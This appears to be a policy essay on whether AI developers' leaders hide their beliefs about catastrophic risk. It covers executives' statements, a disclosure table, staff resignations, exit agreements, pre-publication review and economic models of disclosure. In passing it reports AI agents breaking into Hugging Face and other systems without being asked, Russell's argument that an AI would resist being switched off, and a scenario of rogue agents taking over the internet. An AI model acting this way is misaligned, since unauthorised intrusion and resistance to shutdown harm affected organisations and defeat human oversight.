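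According to the institute, OpenAI's leaders "sometimes" talk about extreme risk. In November 2025 the company wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic, and that the whole field might need to slow down as AI came closer to improving itself. In 2026 it proposed that governments coordinate "containment playbooks" for rogue systems that copy themselves and are hard to recall. The proposal is more specific than most of Sam Altman's public statements because it describes both a danger and a response.

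The contrast between a subsidiary and its parent is sharpest at Google. The institute found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews and that Google's do not. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, expects AGI within a "handful of years" and has called deceptive AI "incredibly dangerous". He has said that the world should take AI risk as seriously as climate change. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent Alphabet, told a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out. In 2026 he spoke of the digital divide and changes to the workforce.

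Pichai and Hassabis may disagree about catastrophic risk, or Pichai may think the subject should be left to Hassabis as the specialist. Either way, the division affects who hears the warnings. Hassabis mostly gives them to journalists and podcast hosts rather than to shareholders of Alphabet, the company Pichai runs, so a study of annual reports would miss them.

Meta rarely addressed extreme risks in its 2025 Future of Life Institute entry, and its leaders offered the strongest arguments against worrying about them. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until November 2025, had called such worries "complete B.S." Mark Zuckerberg was less dismissive. In 2024 he said that he lay awake worrying about an untrustworthy government or company having a very strong AI, and that he thought it made sense to focus on biological weapons. He described deception by AI as a longer-term theoretical risk and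 said Meta concentrated on dangers it could already see. He stated these priorities openly, so they are weak evidence that Meta was hiding anything.

By 2026 the institute saw Meta putting more emphasis on catastrophe, and it linked this to a change of leadership. Alexandr Wang now leads the company's work on superintelligence. Before joining, he co-wrote a paper warning that rogue actors could use superintelligence to engineer biological weapons and hack critical infrastructure. The institute quotes only two of his statements from his time at Meta. They are milder and mostly concern the responsible handling of personal AI, but two statements are too few to show that he has become more guarded.

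Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has warned about catastrophic risk from AI for years, but the institute found that the company itself publishes nothing about extreme risk. Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, told senators in 2023 that there was some chance it would kill everyone, and in 2024 put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20 per cent. He repeated the warning to jurors in 2026 in his lawsuit against Altman, where he had an interest in making his rival's work sound dangerous. The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so Musk's warnings are a poor guide to how his company behaves.

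Arthur Mensch, who heads the French developer Mistral, has called warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics" and argued that large companies use them to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. The near-term danger he sees is AI's influence over how people think and vote. His argument suits his business, since Mistral competes with those large companies, but he is publicly denying a claim of catastrophic risk rather than staying silent about it.

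The Chinese developers say the least, and their silence is the hardest to interpret. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, seldom speaks in public. Beijing reportedly told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so its silence may not be strategic. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, still warned a state-backed conference in 2025 that AI would shake society by taking people's jobs. Alibaba Cloud and its leaders rarely discuss extreme risks. Z.ai's corporate publications don't mention them, but its chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only chief executive of the nine companies in the index to sign the institute's statement on superintelligence.

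The panel gave one grade for information sharing, which covered this indicator and nine others on subjects such as incident reporting and lobbying. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. The other five received a D or a D−. When the Future of Life Institute published the results in July, it quoted Krueger as welcoming the chief executives' recent moves towards a coordinated slowdown but complaining that they were "still not telling people how urgent the risk is".

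### Sam Altman's warnings, 2015 to 2026

Sam Altman has talked about catastrophe since before OpenAI had products, and his tone has changed several times. In 2015, the year he helped to found the company, he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime there would be great companies (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*). The ending suggests that he was at least half joking, although "probably", taken literally, means a chance above 50 per cent. He also wrote a blog post that year on why people should fear machine intelligence.

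Altman was still warning about AI in 2023, after ChatGPT had made him famous. He said the worst case was "lights out for all of us" and wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were existential. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Fortune (2023) remarked that even the industry's leading executives were now raising the alarm.

Sam Altman sounded much calmer by 2025. In an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", he predicted that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society adapts quickly. He also became less supportive of government licensing of AI. At a summit in India in early 2026, he said that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. He added that people would probably need superintelligence to work out new ways of governing it.

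In July 2026 Sam Altman said on a podcast that AI would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". He also called some other companies' visions "quite terrifying" and promised to push back against them. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'* treated this as criticism of those who warn that AI is dangerous, and mentioned Amodei. Altman could also have meant that he feared the futures these companies wanted to build, which would fit his worry about concentrated power.

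Two months later Altman warned again, vaguely, that dealing with the risks ahead "could go very wrong" (The Washington Times, 2026). He soon became more specific. On 14 September, Scribner (2026) reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* that Altman had named loss of control and concentrated power as the two outcomes the world must avoid. Altman said safety techniques had to stay ahead of what the models can do. Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that Altman also welcomed a federal framework for AI safety. He did not explain how loss of control or concentrated power would come about.

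Altman may have changed his mind for good reasons. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT without a catastrophe, which gave some reason for calm but was weak evidence about more powerful systems. He became alarmed again after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. But his calmer period also suited a company trying to reassure investors while it restructured, and his public remarks can't show which mattered more. His warnings have varied more in tone than in what they omit. He has repeatedly given dates for AI progress, but none of these statements after the 2015 quip gives odds or a date for the danger.

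### OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI also changed how it describes its mission. As a nonprofit, it had to state its mission each year on a tax form, and for 2022 and 2023 it wrote that the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On the form for 2024, released in November 2025, it wrote only that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely".

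The list of mission statements in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) includes the word "safely" only for 2022 and 2023, although the article reports that every filing before the 2024 form contained it. Every form from 2016 to 2023 mentioned building or deploying "safe" AI, so the 2024 form was the first to leave out safety altogether. It also dropped the phrase about financial return.

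Ebrahim took the change as a sign that OpenAI now put profit ahead of safety. He argued that it would be hard to hold the company's boards accountable for a goal that their mission does not mention. OpenAI answered that its aim of benefiting humanity had not changed, and it still discusses safety on its website. The shorter wording also closely matches how OpenAI described its mission in its 2018 charter. The change may well matter to a court or regulator deciding what the directors owe the public. But it is poor evidence of strategic silence, because a mission statement states aims, and OpenAI did not conceal any belief about danger by shortening it.

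### Cause, likelihood, date and plan

The table below shows which developers, or their chief executives, have publicly stated the four elements that would make a warning useful. "None" means neither the Future of Life Institute nor the press accounts recorded such a statement.

Anthropic is the only company with an entry in every column, but its entries come from different claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science there, came closer to a complete statement in September 2026, when he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. TechSpot quoted him as adding that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with human aims.

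| Company | Cause | Likelihood | Date | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Faults that grow as AI builds its successors; rogue agents; biological weapons | 10 to 25 per cent for any catastrophe (Amodei) | Six months to a year for rogue agents to take over the internet, without more safeguards | Slower development; the option of a verified pause |
| OpenAI | Loss of control, including systems that copy themselves; concentrated power | None | None for the danger | An international body that can slow development; containment playbooks |
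| Google DeepMind | Deceptive or uncontrollable AI | None | None for the danger; AGI within a "handful of years" | Slower development; support for a coordinated pause |
| Alphabet, its parent | None | None | None | None |
| Meta | Powerful AI in untrustworthy hands; biological weapons | None | None | A safety framework that covers loss of control |
| xAI | AI far more intelligent than people takes charge (Musk) | 10 to 20 per cent (Musk) | None | Slower development (Musk) |
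| Mistral | Rejects the claim | Rejects the claim | Rejects the claim | Rejects the claim |
| Z.ai | None | None | None | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe (Zhang) |
| DeepSeek | None | None | None | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | None | None | None |

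## Whether silence hides what insiders believe

Sam Altman warns of catastrophe without giving its odds, and Sundar Pichai of Google seldom mentions it. Neither is being strategically silent unless he believes something he is not saying. People who suspect concealment usually argue that laboratory employees think a catastrophe fairly likely, that their employers' public statements convey less alarm, and that the executives who approve those statements share their employees' fears, so the milder wording must be deliberate. There is good evidence that many employees are afraid, but much less evidence about what executives privately think.

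### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," he wrote, meaning by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he had heard the same people express fear in private.

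This comes close to an accusation of strategic silence, but Coxon did not name any executives or quote any private remarks. The next day, in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that serious industry leaders were "on record" about the potential for human extinction. Both claims can be true if executives admit that extinction is possible but hide how likely they think it is.

Coxon described the staff of his two employers differently. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his account, understood the danger but were locked in a race. If he is right, many people at OpenAI have no fear to hide, and his charge of concealment fits Anthropic best, although Anthropic says more about catastrophe than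 any of its competitors.

He had little to gain from the accusation. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He also volunteered that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which makes him more believable. But he had worked there for only four months, which gave him little time to learn what its executives think.

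### Replies from people still employed

Less than an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied to Coxon on X. "Jacob is correct here," he began. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent and admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. He added that the company was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to have one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that the figure was a personal estimate and not a company forecast.

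Hubinger's figure was no higher than the 10 to 25 per cent that his chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already given in public. Amodei's range covers more outcomes than extinction and has no deadline, so Hubinger's estimate is gloomier, but Anthropic had not kept double-digit odds secret. The admission about the missing plan was more awkward for the company. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and "unprecedented risks". The spokesperson also pointed to its testing and its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was vaguer than what Hubinger had written, but Anthropic had said as early as 2023 that nobody knew how to make very powerful AI safe.

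Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, gave the best evidence about executives. "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," he wrote. This is one manager's impression of his colleagues, and he did not say whether senior employees were concealing their concern. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's leaders on preparing for AGI, made a similar remark about OpenAI in October 2024 in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. He distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time, so the leaders could agree with him and still be optimistic.

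One member of OpenAI's board has been blunter in public. Paul Christiano, who once led the company's alignment work, joined its board and safety committee on 9 September. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he wrote that he expected humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence unless alignment methods improved before anyone built it, and that most people could die as a result.

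Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine warnings from those 72 hours, several by people still working at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

People who resign in protest are likely to be more alarmed than those who stay, and people who reply in support of a viral post are also self-selected. If a laboratory employed 2,000 researchers and only 5 per cent of them expected disaster, a hundred people could post frightening messages while the other 1,900 kept working and said nothing. Nine warnings are therefore weak evidence of what the typical employee believes. An anonymous survey of all staff, with separate results for executives, would be far more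 informative.

The July 2026 letter on pacing AI development is better evidence of how widespread the worry is. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic signed it. But a signatory could want the means to slow down without having any particular estimate of the risk. The fear is also not limited to insiders. Nolan cited a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

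The head of Anthropic's alignment science team has voiced fears publicly, so if the company was trying to hide what its employees feared, it did not fully succeed. Hubinger, Marks and Wang all spoke while employed there, and the press reported their words around the world. But Marks and Wang stressed that they wrote in a personal capacity, which shows that employees can be candid without the company committing itself to a position.

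### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous models, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, so he might be expected to know what the company left out of its safety documents.

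The OpenAI safety employee who resigned thought that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and needed safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI releases a system and strengthens its guardrails when problems emerge. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quoted his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down.

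Robinson and OpenAI disagreed about how carefully the company works. In Reuters's account of his complaint, he did not accuse executives of cutting a finding from a safety report or hiding an estimate from the public, though he had the access to notice either. His resignation is therefore strong evidence that at least one senior safety employee thought the company reckless, but weak evidence of concealment.

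Critics of such departures doubt the leavers' motives. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an account of the affair by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports internet users' complaints that people discover their conscience only after they have made their money. These users wanted everyone who resigns on principle to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. The request is reasonable, and disclosure would also help readers compare Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI, with Coxon, who gave up his unvested shares.

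### Private messages in Musk v. OpenAI

Private messages are usually better evidence of belief than public statements, because they are not written for the public. Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding as a nonprofit made many such messages public. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* catalogues the trial exhibits released up to 30 April 2026.

Several of the early messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* are about catastrophe. In the first, from May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". That November he proposed bylaws requiring OpenAI's board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. In another email that month, Musk called AI potentially "the biggest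 near-term existential threat". In 2017 two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that the point of OpenAI was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they feared he might become the dictator.

The messages were no more alarming than what the founders were saying publicly. Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and Altman joked in 2015 that AI would probably end the world. The messages are therefore evidence that the founders were not concealing catastrophic risk in those years.

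They do reveal gaps between private and public views on other subjects. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported that Brockman's journal described the nonprofit mission as "a lie". In a 2016 email that OpenAI itself released, Sutskever wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything helped with recruitment for the time being. The silence he was planning concerned methods, not danger. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review before release, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Her complaint was about his candour with her on procedure.

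The trial was a poor place to look for executives' current beliefs. Most of the exhibits in Field's list date from 2015 to 2020, and lawyers chose them for a dispute about a charity. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* that the judge told counsel, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." If Altman had written down in 2025 how likely he thought human extinction was, neither side would have had much reason to show it to the jury.

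### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Contracts can stop insiders from saying what they believe. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

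Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in the documents, that he had not known about it, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company papers with such provisions and his signature on them. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless it had made the same promise to them. They still had to protect confidential information.

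That duty was the main subject of the "right to warn" letter of June 2024. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the signatories included eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be at fault, and that whistleblower laws offered little help because they focus on illegal conduct. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risk, set up an anonymous channel to boards, regulators and independent experts, and tolerate public disclosure when other channels failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline.

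As Platformer noted, the signatories offered few details about the dangers they had in mind. Their contracts may have prevented them, or they may have had general worries and no secret findings. OpenAI's retreat in May 2024 from the ban on criticism in its exit agreements provides a rough test. If the ban had been hiding an alarming private estimate of the risk, one might expect former employees to have described it since. Kokotajlo, Brundage and Robinson have all criticised OpenAI since then, but mainly for its culture and its lack of readiness. The test is imperfect because an internal estimate could still be confidential.

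OpenAI still enforces confidentiality. In October 2026 it said it had parted with three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and press reports described them as safety and alignment researchers. Joshua Achiam, the company's former chief futurist, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets, but he objected that OpenAI had not said what kind of information was involved. He was right to object, because dismissing someone for revealing a suppressed risk assessment would be strong evidence of concealment, unlike a routine dismissal for leaking model designs.

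Other companies have used similar clauses. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included a promise not to criticise the company. It said it was removing such terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. In March 2025 Meta enforced a non-disparagement clause that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, had signed when she left in 2017. It persuaded an arbitrator to bar her from promoting her memoir, *Careless People*. Meta called the book false and defamatory, but the arbitrator ruled only on the contract. The book covers subjects such as Facebook's dealings with China and its treatment of staff, so the case is not evidence of Meta's view of AI catastrophe, but it gives other former employees a reason to keep quiet.

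### Review before publication

Companies can also filter what their researchers publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" research about generative AI. Current and former staff said the company had held back work that made its Gemini model look worse than competitors' models, and a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws. Such an embargo mostly protects commercial secrets. It could also delay bad news about safety, but the Financial Times described no suppressed estimate of catastrophic risk.

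The allegations about OpenAI are more directly relevant. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Brundage gave a milder account. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too tight for him. Morning Overview (2025) relayed claims that OpenAI had also grown guarded about research on how AI might reduce jobs and wages. OpenAI told Wired, which first reported those claims, that it had broadened its economic research since hiring a chief economist.

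Kokotajlo and Brundage both experienced the review firsthand and agree that it became a constraint, but neither account establishes why. A reviewer may delete a sentence about extinction because it would frighten investors, because it reveals a method, or because the evidence for it is poor. Successive drafts with the reviewers' comments would usually show the reason, and OpenAI could let an outside auditor see them without publishing them.

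### Sincere disbelief

A company that thinks catastrophe is far-fetched has no fears to hide, and some leading researchers do think so. Yann LeCun gave his reasons while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate. In their view, people have that wish because they evolved as social animals who competed for rank, and a machine would have it only if somebody built it in. LeCun later added that language models lack lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan, and that engineers would make more capable systems safe gradually, as they had with jet engines.

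Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered that a machine could resist being switched off without wanting to dominate. If its goal is to fetch coffee, it can't do so once it is switched off, and almost any other goal gives it the same reason to protect itself.

LeCun rejected this argument at the time. It now looks stronger than his own, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other organisations' systems without anyone asking them to. Even if he was wrong, he may have believed what he said.

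LeCun's sincerity is fairly easy to check because his incentives changed. In November 2025 he announced that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, and he still thinks doom is very unlikely. If he had been hiding fears for Meta's sake, he could have voiced them after leaving. The check is imperfect because he now runs another AI company, but he also published his argument years before ChatGPT gave Meta a commercial reason to play down the danger.

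Arthur Mensch of Mistral goes further and doubts AGI itself. In 2024 he told the New York Times that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in AGI. His disbelief would look insincere if Mistral's internal plans showed that the company was paying people to prepare for loss of control while publicly dismissing it, but no such evidence has come to light.

Altman's beliefs are harder to determine. In 2026 he told the New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He may have meant that he finds the field's fears exaggerated, or only that he dislikes its style. Five months later he named loss of control as one of two outcomes the world must avoid, so it is unlikely that he gives no odds simply because he doesn't believe in the risk.

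### Uncertainty and motivated reasoning

An executive may also give no odds because she has no estimate she trusts. Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called the pace of development "frankly terrifying" in his reply to Hubinger, but said he did not know his probability of literal extinction. Even people who give a number may mean little by it. Axios observed in its piece on the extinction debate that 10 per cent can be laboratory shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

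Someone who considers any probability from 1 to 40 per cent reasonable can still give that range, and legislators would learn from it that she does not think the danger negligible. Uncertainty about the odds is also no reason to leave out the cause or the plan. A company's decisions could help show whether it is uncertain or concealing what it believes. If its board used a probability of catastrophe when it approved a model's release or bought insurance, it trusted the figure enough to act on it and can't call it too unreliable to mention. If the company's records contain only conflicting guesses that nobody used, it is probably telling the truth about its uncertainty.

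Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion partly because it is convenient, without noticing. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues demonstrated it in a 1995 experiment. They gave pairs of participants the papers from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, had one play the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and offered a reward for guessing what the judge had awarded. Those playing the plaintiff guessed higher, and the gap between the two sides was more than twice as large when people knew their role before they read the papers.

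AI executives know which conclusion would favor their company long before they have read all the evidence, so they might honestly underestimate a danger that threatens their business. Private messages could distinguish this motivated reasoning from concealment, because only someone concealing a belief would say something different in private. Forecasts could also distinguish the two if people recorded them before joining a company and again after selling their shares.

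Marks's remark that senior employees worry more fits this explanation poorly, since senior employees usually have the most money at stake. But their interests may distort their judgment in another way, because an executive can admit the danger to herself and still be too easily persuaded that the world is safer if her company builds the technology first. Coxon described something like this at Anthropic, where he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped to justify pressing on. Altman used the same reasoning in a May 2015 email to Musk, writing that if AI was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He was probably sincere, since he wrote that in private before OpenAI existed, but he was also about to propose starting his own laboratory.

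## Competition and what speaking or staying silent signals

An executive who thinks AI might kill everyone has to decide whether saying so would help or hurt her company against its competitors. That depends partly on what people conclude if she says nothing. Silence does her little harm if they assume nothing in particular, but if they assume the worst, she does better to speak.

### Why silence should unravel

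In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, each explained why a seller may not be able to hide bad news by staying silent. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who can show or withhold information about his product. Buyers expect whatever he withholds to be unfavourable, so sellers with good news show it. This makes the silent sellers look worse, which gives the best of them a reason to speak too, in a process economists call unravelling.

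Suppose five developers privately put the chance that their AI will cause a catastrophe at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 per cent. Each can prove its figure at no cost. The public knows the five figures but not which developer holds which, so it assigns every silent developer the average of the silent group. At first all five are silent, and each looks like a 6 per cent risk. The 2 per cent developer can look four points safer by publishing, so it does. The average of the other four is then 7 per cent, so the 4 per cent developer also has a reason to publish.

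| Estimates of those still silent | What the public assumes about each | Next to speak | Points it gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 per cent | The 2 per cent developer | 4 |
| 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7 per cent | The 4 per cent developer | 3 |
| 6, 8, 10 | 8 per cent | The 6 per cent developer | 2 |
| 8, 10 | 9 per cent | The 8 per cent developer | 1 |
| 10 | 10 per cent | Nobody | 0 |

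The 10 per cent developer gains nothing by speaking, but the public can now work out its figure even if it stays silent. All this happens without a disclosure law.

### Why silence survives

Speaking usually costs a developer money. To prove its estimate, it has to reveal tests and forecasts that competitors can use, and it may give evidence to people who later sue it. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that such costs can stop the unravelling partway. Suppose each percentage point of perceived risk costs a developer $1 billion in lost business, and speaking costs $3.5 billion. While everyone is silent, the 2 per cent developer looks like a 6 per cent risk and loses $6 billion. It would lose only $5.5 billion by speaking, $2 billion for its risk and $3.5 billion for the disclosure, so it speaks. The other four now look like 7 per cent risks and lose $7 billion each. The 4 per cent developer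 would lose $7.5 billion by speaking, so it stays silent, and the other three have even less reason to speak.

Silence makes the 4 per cent developer look almost twice as dangerous as it is, and the 10 per cent developer look three percentage points safer, which saves the latter $3 billion. The public can't tell the silent developers apart, so silence doesn't prove that a developer's estimate is frightening. The result also depends heavily on the cost of speaking. At $500 million, all but the developer with the highest estimate would still speak, and at $4.5 billion none would. Making disclosure cheaper, for example by letting developers show sensitive tests to a confidential auditor, might therefore lead several developers to disclose their estimates at once.

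Silence also persists when the public doubts that a developer has an estimate, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose speaking is free again, but five more developers have never made an estimate and can't prove it. The public assumes that these five are average, at 6 per cent. The developers at 2, 4 and 6 per cent publish, as before. The seven silent developers then average just under 7 per cent, because the five without estimates pull the average down. The developers at 8 and 10 per cent would look worse if they published, so they stay silent, and the public can't tell them from the five without estimates.

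AI companies can quite easily hide their estimates of catastrophic risk by staying silent, because an outsider can't distinguish a company whose staff, like Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, have no estimate from one that has an estimate and keeps it private.

Verrecchia and Dye both assumed that whoever speaks can prove the claim. Developers mostly can't prove an estimate of catastrophic risk. A car maker can let other people repeat its crash tests, but nobody can test a catastrophe estimate that way, and a company that says 10 per cent may have been right even if no catastrophe follows. A developer that privately believes the risk is 10 per cent could announce 2 per cent. The public knows this, so it learns nothing from any developer that announces 2 per cent. Economists call such statements cheap talk, meaning claims that anyone can make freely and nobody can check. If low figures are cheap talk,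 the safest developer can't distinguish itself by speaking, and the unravelling never begins.

Outsiders could at least check whether a company's public risk estimate matches the one it uses internally. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like that of employees. He intended them to verify promises about safety and pace, but they could also compare public and internal estimates. They couldn't confirm that a public estimate of 10 per cent is correct, but they could report it if managers' planning documents assumed 20 per cent.

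People tend to believe a statement that hurts the speaker. A chief executive who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent is more credible than one who puts it at 1 per cent, if the higher figure is bad for business.

### Customers, recruits and rivals

Amodei and Musk have given odds, both in double digits, whereas unravelling would have led the companies that expected the least harm to give theirs first. No one seems to infer from Alibaba's silence that it expects something worse than 25 per cent. One reason is that these figures describe AI in general. Amodei's range includes disasters that other companies cause, so a customer can't conclude from it that Claude is more dangerous than ChatGPT.

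Customers have little reason to punish a company for stating a high probability that AI will cause human extinction. A hospital that switched from Claude to a model from a quieter company would be no safer from extinction. The hospital has more to fear from an AI agent that breaks into its patient records, so it might well leave a supplier that admitted its model had this fault. This could help explain why executives speak more freely about risks to humanity than about what their next model might do.

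Recruits are a different audience because many AI researchers already worry about catastrophic risk. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice. When these candidates accept, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

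This is Amodei's account, and he hears more from people who chose Anthropic than from those put off by its warnings. If he is right, developers that take danger seriously have an advantage in hiring. But that advantage may come more from their practices than from saying frankly how likely they think a catastrophe is, because a candidate can find out whether a company lets in outside evaluators but can't easily check a probability.

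Rivals can benefit when a company admits a risk. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced new safety practices after it found that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Around the same time, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI had therefore accepted a possible delay that its closest competitor did not have to face. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might release models on different schedules while both prepared to sell shares.

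### The cost of speaking alone

Astra illustrates a common explanation for the lack of specific warnings. A company that is alone in naming a danger bears the whole cost, while every company shares the benefit. Suppose a detailed warning would persuade Congress to fund defences worth $1 billion to each of five developers, but the developer that issues it would lose $3 billion in sales to the other four. Together the five would gain $5 billion, because the lost sales only move between them. The one that issued the warning would be $2 billion worse off, so each waits for another to do it. If all five issued the warning on the same day, customers would have no quieter company to switch to, and most of the cost would disappear.

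Researchers use the collective action problem to explain why developers don't slow down. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites Amanda Askell and colleagues, who described a race to the bottom on safety in which developers would all gain from cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting. He also recalls the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing also complained of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

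Speaking about a danger hurts a company's competitive position much less than pausing does, though, because the company can keep training instead of giving up its lead. Amodei's September essay is the best test so far, because he described a particular danger without waiting for anyone else. In his scenario, a swarm of rogue agents would take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His competitors endorsed his call when they could have reassured customers that their own products were safe.

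Amodei's warning embarrassed a competitor as well as Anthropic, because he based the scenario on the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. He added that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents, and that it would be a mistake to blame one company. Anthropic was also in a strong position. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was winning the AI race and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. A smaller developer with nervous customers might have suffered more for giving the same warning.

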